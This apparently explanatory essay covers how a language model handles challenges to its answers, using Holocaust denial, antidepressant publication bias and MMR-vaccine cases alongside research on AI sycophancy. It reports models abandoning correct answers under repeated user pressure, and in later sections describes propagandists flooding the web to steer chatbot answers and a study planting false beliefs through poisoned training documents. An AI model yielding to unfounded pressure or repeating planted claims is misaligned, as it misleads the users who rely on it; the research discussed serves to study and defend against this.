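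That leaves the perpetrators' own records. In January 1943 the SS officer Hermann Höfle reported by radio that 1,274,166 Jews had arrived at four camps in occupied Poland by the end of 1942. British codebreakers intercepted the message, but historians noticed it only in 2000. A report by the SS statistician Richard Korherr, which has been known since the 1940s, gives the same number. Korherr evidently used the camps' figures, so the two counts are not independent. But the match is strong evidence that both documents are genuine, since a forger would hardly have left one unnoticed in an archive for over fifty years.

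A denier might answer that the camps were only stops on the way to somewhere else. In October 1943, however, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told his generals that the "evacuation" of the Jews meant their extermination. A sound recording survives. The model could reply:

> Allied governments did spread some false atrocity stories, and the Soviet figure for Auschwitz was far too high. But even if you leave out everything those governments said, SS records show that 1,274,166 Jews had arrived at four camps by the end of 1942, and Himmler told his generals that the SS was exterminating the Jews. Historians reach the total of about six million by combining those records with other German reports and comparing population figures from before and after the war. If you think a particular document is forged, which one is it, and why do you think so?

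This reply concedes two real faults without softening the conclusion. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) raises the possibility that users keep a false belief when models mix the correction with hedges and agreeable phrases.

### A medical literature with its failures missing

Suppose a user asks whether antidepressants work, and the model answers that they beat a placebo in nearly every published trial. The user objects that drug companies didn't publish the trials that failed.

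The challenge that journals make antidepressants look more effective than the trials showed is specific and correct. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues compared journal articles with the US drug regulator's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. Of the trials published in journals, 94% looked positive, but the regulator judged only 51% of all 74 to be positive. Most of the rest never appeared in a journal, and 11 appeared in a form that made them look successful.

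As with the acupuncture trials that Vickers and colleagues counted, the journals gave little idea of how often the treatment failed. Here, though, the regulator's files supply much of the missing evidence. They put the average advantage over placebo at 0.31 standard deviations, a measure of how much patients' scores vary, compared with 0.41 in the journals. The model should change its answer:

> You're right, and I shouldn't have relied on the published trials. The US regulator's files on 74 trials show that about half were positive. Taken together, the 74 trials still favour the drugs over placebo, but the benefit is about a quarter smaller than in the published results. That is an average over many patients, so it doesn't settle whether one of these drugs would help you.

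If the user then concluded that antidepressants do nothing, the model should disagree, because the files that exposed the bias also show a benefit.

### The same charge again

A third user asks whether the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. The model says no. When the user objects that drug companies pay for vaccine research, the model points to Japan, which stopped using the combined vaccine in 1993. Autism diagnoses in Yokohama continued to rise among children born afterwards. That comparison can't rule out a very rare effect, but it is strong evidence that the vaccine isn't a major cause. The user replies, "You're just repeating your biased training data," and then says it again.

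People repeat a charge about as readily when it is false as when it is true, so the repetition has a likelihood ratio near 1. Even a little more weight would soon add up. If a model started at 95% confidence and divided its odds by 1.5 at each repetition, five repetitions would bring it down to about 71%, even though the user had offered no evidence.

It is still reasonable for the model to check its reasoning once. After that, it can be brief:

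> I've checked my reasoning and my answer is the same. The Yokohama figures show what happened after the vaccine was withdrawn, regardless of who paid for other studies. If you have a study or record that points the other way, I'll look at it.

The model shouldn't become more confident either. People who are right often can't cite a source.

### What an accusation of bias has to show

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, argues that dismissing people as biased takes more than most accusers think. In an example he borrows from David Christensen, the man next to you at a school music contest thinks Aksel played better than Kirsten, and you then learn that he is Aksel's father. It seems fair to discount his opinion. But if he is also a professional contest judge, trained to avoid favouring his own students, you can no longer assume that fatherhood has distorted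 his judgement.

Someone who accuses another person of bias needs reason to think that some influence distorts judgements of the kind in dispute and that it applies to that person. They should also have looked for anything that might offset it. It isn't enough to reason, "I'm right, so anyone who disagrees must be biased," because that would let people dismiss every opponent, however well informed.

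People also tend to see bias in others more than in themselves. They judge others by their behavior but themselves by introspection, which doesn't reveal most biases. In one survey that Ballantyne cites, 94% of college teachers rated their own work above average. He concludes that people who know about this blind spot can dismiss their opponents less often than they would like, and should hold some controversial views with less confidence.

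The same applies to a model that suspects a user of bad faith, because it is also alleging bias. It can't rule out its own bias by introspection, since models' descriptions of themselves are a poor guide to what they learned.

Worsnip, in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, gives a reason not to ignore motives altogether. He imagines Connor, a billionaire who sincerely believes that income tax is theft and has sophisticated arguments for it. Connor would be likely to hold this belief if his interests had shaped his reasoning, and psychologists have found that such reasoning is common. Worsnip therefore thinks that Connor should be somewhat less confident, and that others commit no fallacy by raising the point. Re-examining his arguments may not help Connor, because his interests can shape that reasoning too.

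This is a serious objection to judging content alone, especially in disputes over how much weight to give each piece of evidence. It matters less when the evidence can be checked directly, since a user's motives don't change the contents of Höfle's message. A model also rarely has information about a user's interests, but it often has information about those of a ministry or a drug company whose documents it is processing.

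Worsnip's argument can count against the model too. If a model says that its developer's products are safe, that answer is convenient for the developer. A user who points this out has a fair reason to ask for outside evidence.

### Models that give way

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user against its own better evidence. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested when it happens by putting 200 questions to eight models with step-by-step reasoning turned off. After the first answer, a scripted user pushed a wrong answer or an opinion three times. The researchers compared plain repetition with 12 other kinds of pressure, including appeals to authority and despair.

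The models ended up endorsing the user's answer in 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts. On logic puzzles, they did so 6.4% of the time when a single clue refuted the user's answer, but 48.0% of the time when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues. Most of these concessions came on puzzles the models couldn't reliably solve. Two of the models were also tested with maximum reasoning, and neither conceded on any puzzle.

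Plain repetition worked as well as any other kind of pressure, producing agreement in 15.0% of conversations, compared with 12.9% for fallacious arguments and 13.2% for emotional appeals. Agreement usually came after the first push. By contrast, *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that repeated challenge was the least effective kind of pressure on its three models, so the effect of wording may depend on the model.

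Making a false counter-claim seems to do more damage than expressing doubt alone. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, while false counter-claims reversed 13% to 27.5% of correct judgements.

Newer models resist unfounded challenges well on average, but not on every problem. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models correct solutions to engineering problems while a student insisted they were wrong. GPT-6 Astra confirmed the solutions 96.5% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1 92.5%. Some failures came from problems that a model couldn't solve anyway, but the commercial models still rejected the correct solution 12.4% of the time on problems they had already solved. Gemini 4 Argon did so least often (1.6%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro most often (25.5%).

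None of these tests pressured a model by claiming that its training data was biased. If the pattern carries over, that claim will rarely change a model's answer about the boiling point of water. It will work better on questions about a closed trial or a remote battle, where the facts are harder to check and the corpus is also more likely to be slanted.

### Models that won't be corrected

Pressure can also improve answers. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small open models multiple-choice questions and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One model, Qwen3-4B, had initially answered 66% correctly. When it had room for a full reply, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers but corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. When it had to reply in 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy did not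 improve.

Let *a* be the share of answers that were right at first, *k* the share of right answers that the model abandons, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The challenge changes accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

which is positive only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B that threshold is 76%. With the same rates, a model that was right 95% of the time would lose about 11 points. An unsupported challenge is therefore a good reason to check an answer on a subject where the model often errs, and a poor reason to change one where it is nearly always right.

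Making a model firmer can also make it less responsive to good evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, measured how often models adopted an answer suggested by a user or by a source described as trustworthy. Half the suggestions were wrong answers to questions the model had got right, and half were right answers to questions it had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions against sycophancy also made models less likely to follow trustworthy sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. An instruction to resist charges of bias would probably also make a model reject some fair corrections.

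Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had already found this problem in training. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, they had two models debate trivia questions, then used the dialogues to train other models to resist persuasion, to accept it, or to do whichever was appropriate. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B.

| Further training | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
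|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% |
| Accept only | 20.9% | 62.6% |
| Both | 53.0% | 59.2% |

Training the model only to resist challenges made it reject most valid corrections. Training it on both kinds of example kept most of the benefit with little loss. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, training on both improved both scores, to 80.4% and 68.7%. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) likewise warns that existing methods of reducing sycophancy often make models ignore valid feedback and defend wrong answers.

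Balanced training may still fail against a slanted corpus. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that one of their trained models changed its answer mainly when it estimated that the alternative was more probable. That works for trivia, where its estimates are usually sound. But if most of the corpus repeats a false official claim, the model will rate the truth as improbable and tend to reject it. Developers therefore need to test models with corrections that contradict the corpus and are backed by good evidence.

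### Flooding the web

Instead of arguing with a model, someone who wants to change its answers can publish enough pages that the model learns from them or finds them in a search. The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims. A user who says this network has corrupted a model's answers about Ukraine is making a specific challenge, and several studies are relevant to it.

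In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about 33% of their answers. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots debunked the stories in about 48% of answers and gave no clear verdict in about 18%. The prompts included leading questions and requests from people posing as propagandists, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary users would see the claims.

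Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect than NewsGuard did. They gave 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, from Manchester and Bern. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites. Alyukov and colleagues attribute those references to gaps in the available information, not to successful manipulation. Thirteen prompts make a small test, but the difference from NewsGuard's figure shows how much the results depend on the choice of questions.

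Later work also suggests that gaps in coverage matter. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. On such topics, a model that sets the suspect sites aside may find no independent source, and it should tell the user if so.

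Language also matters. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones, though they didn't necessarily endorse those sources. The share didn't rise before the election, which suggests that the citations more likely came from how the assistants ordinarily search than from a campaign aimed at voters.

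These results mostly concern retrieval, so they don't show how much the network has affected what models learn in training. It could have some effect. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents, and at one dose the models gave the planted answer at least 95.8% of the time when asked directly. But the researchers controlled that training, whereas a propagandist has to compete with everything else on the web and get past a developer's filters.

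### When the critic is right

The four questions may seem to protect whatever most documents already claim, because the critic has to supply evidence while the model looks for surviving support in a corpus that the majority wrote.

The geochemist Clair Patterson was in roughly this position in 1965, when he argued that typical Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. Most medical researchers thought ordinary lead levels were natural and harmless. Their leading authority was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the makers of leaded petrol. Toxicologists dismissed Patterson as an outsider, and in 1971 the National Research Council left him off its panel on lead in the air.

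Patterson's challenge would have passed the test. He disputed a specific claim, arguing that researchers had set the natural level of lead far too high. He had found that lead from ordinary laboratories contaminated samples, and with cleaner methods he had measured more lead near the surface of the ocean than in deep water, as one would expect if the lead came from recent pollution. In 1969 he and his colleagues reported that recent Greenland snow held at least 200 times as much lead as ice from about 800 BC. Apart from research funded by the lead industry, there was little evidence that ordinary levels were natural. A model that relied on the number of documents would have favored Kehoe's view, but checking the evidence behind those documents should have lowered its confidence in him.

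The test is less useful to a critic who is right but has no evidence yet. A user in 1950 who suspected the petrol companies would have had no measurements, and a model would have had no grounds to say that Americans' lead levels were unnatural. The model could still have told the user that much of the research came from one laboratory, and that the companies selling the lead were paying for it.
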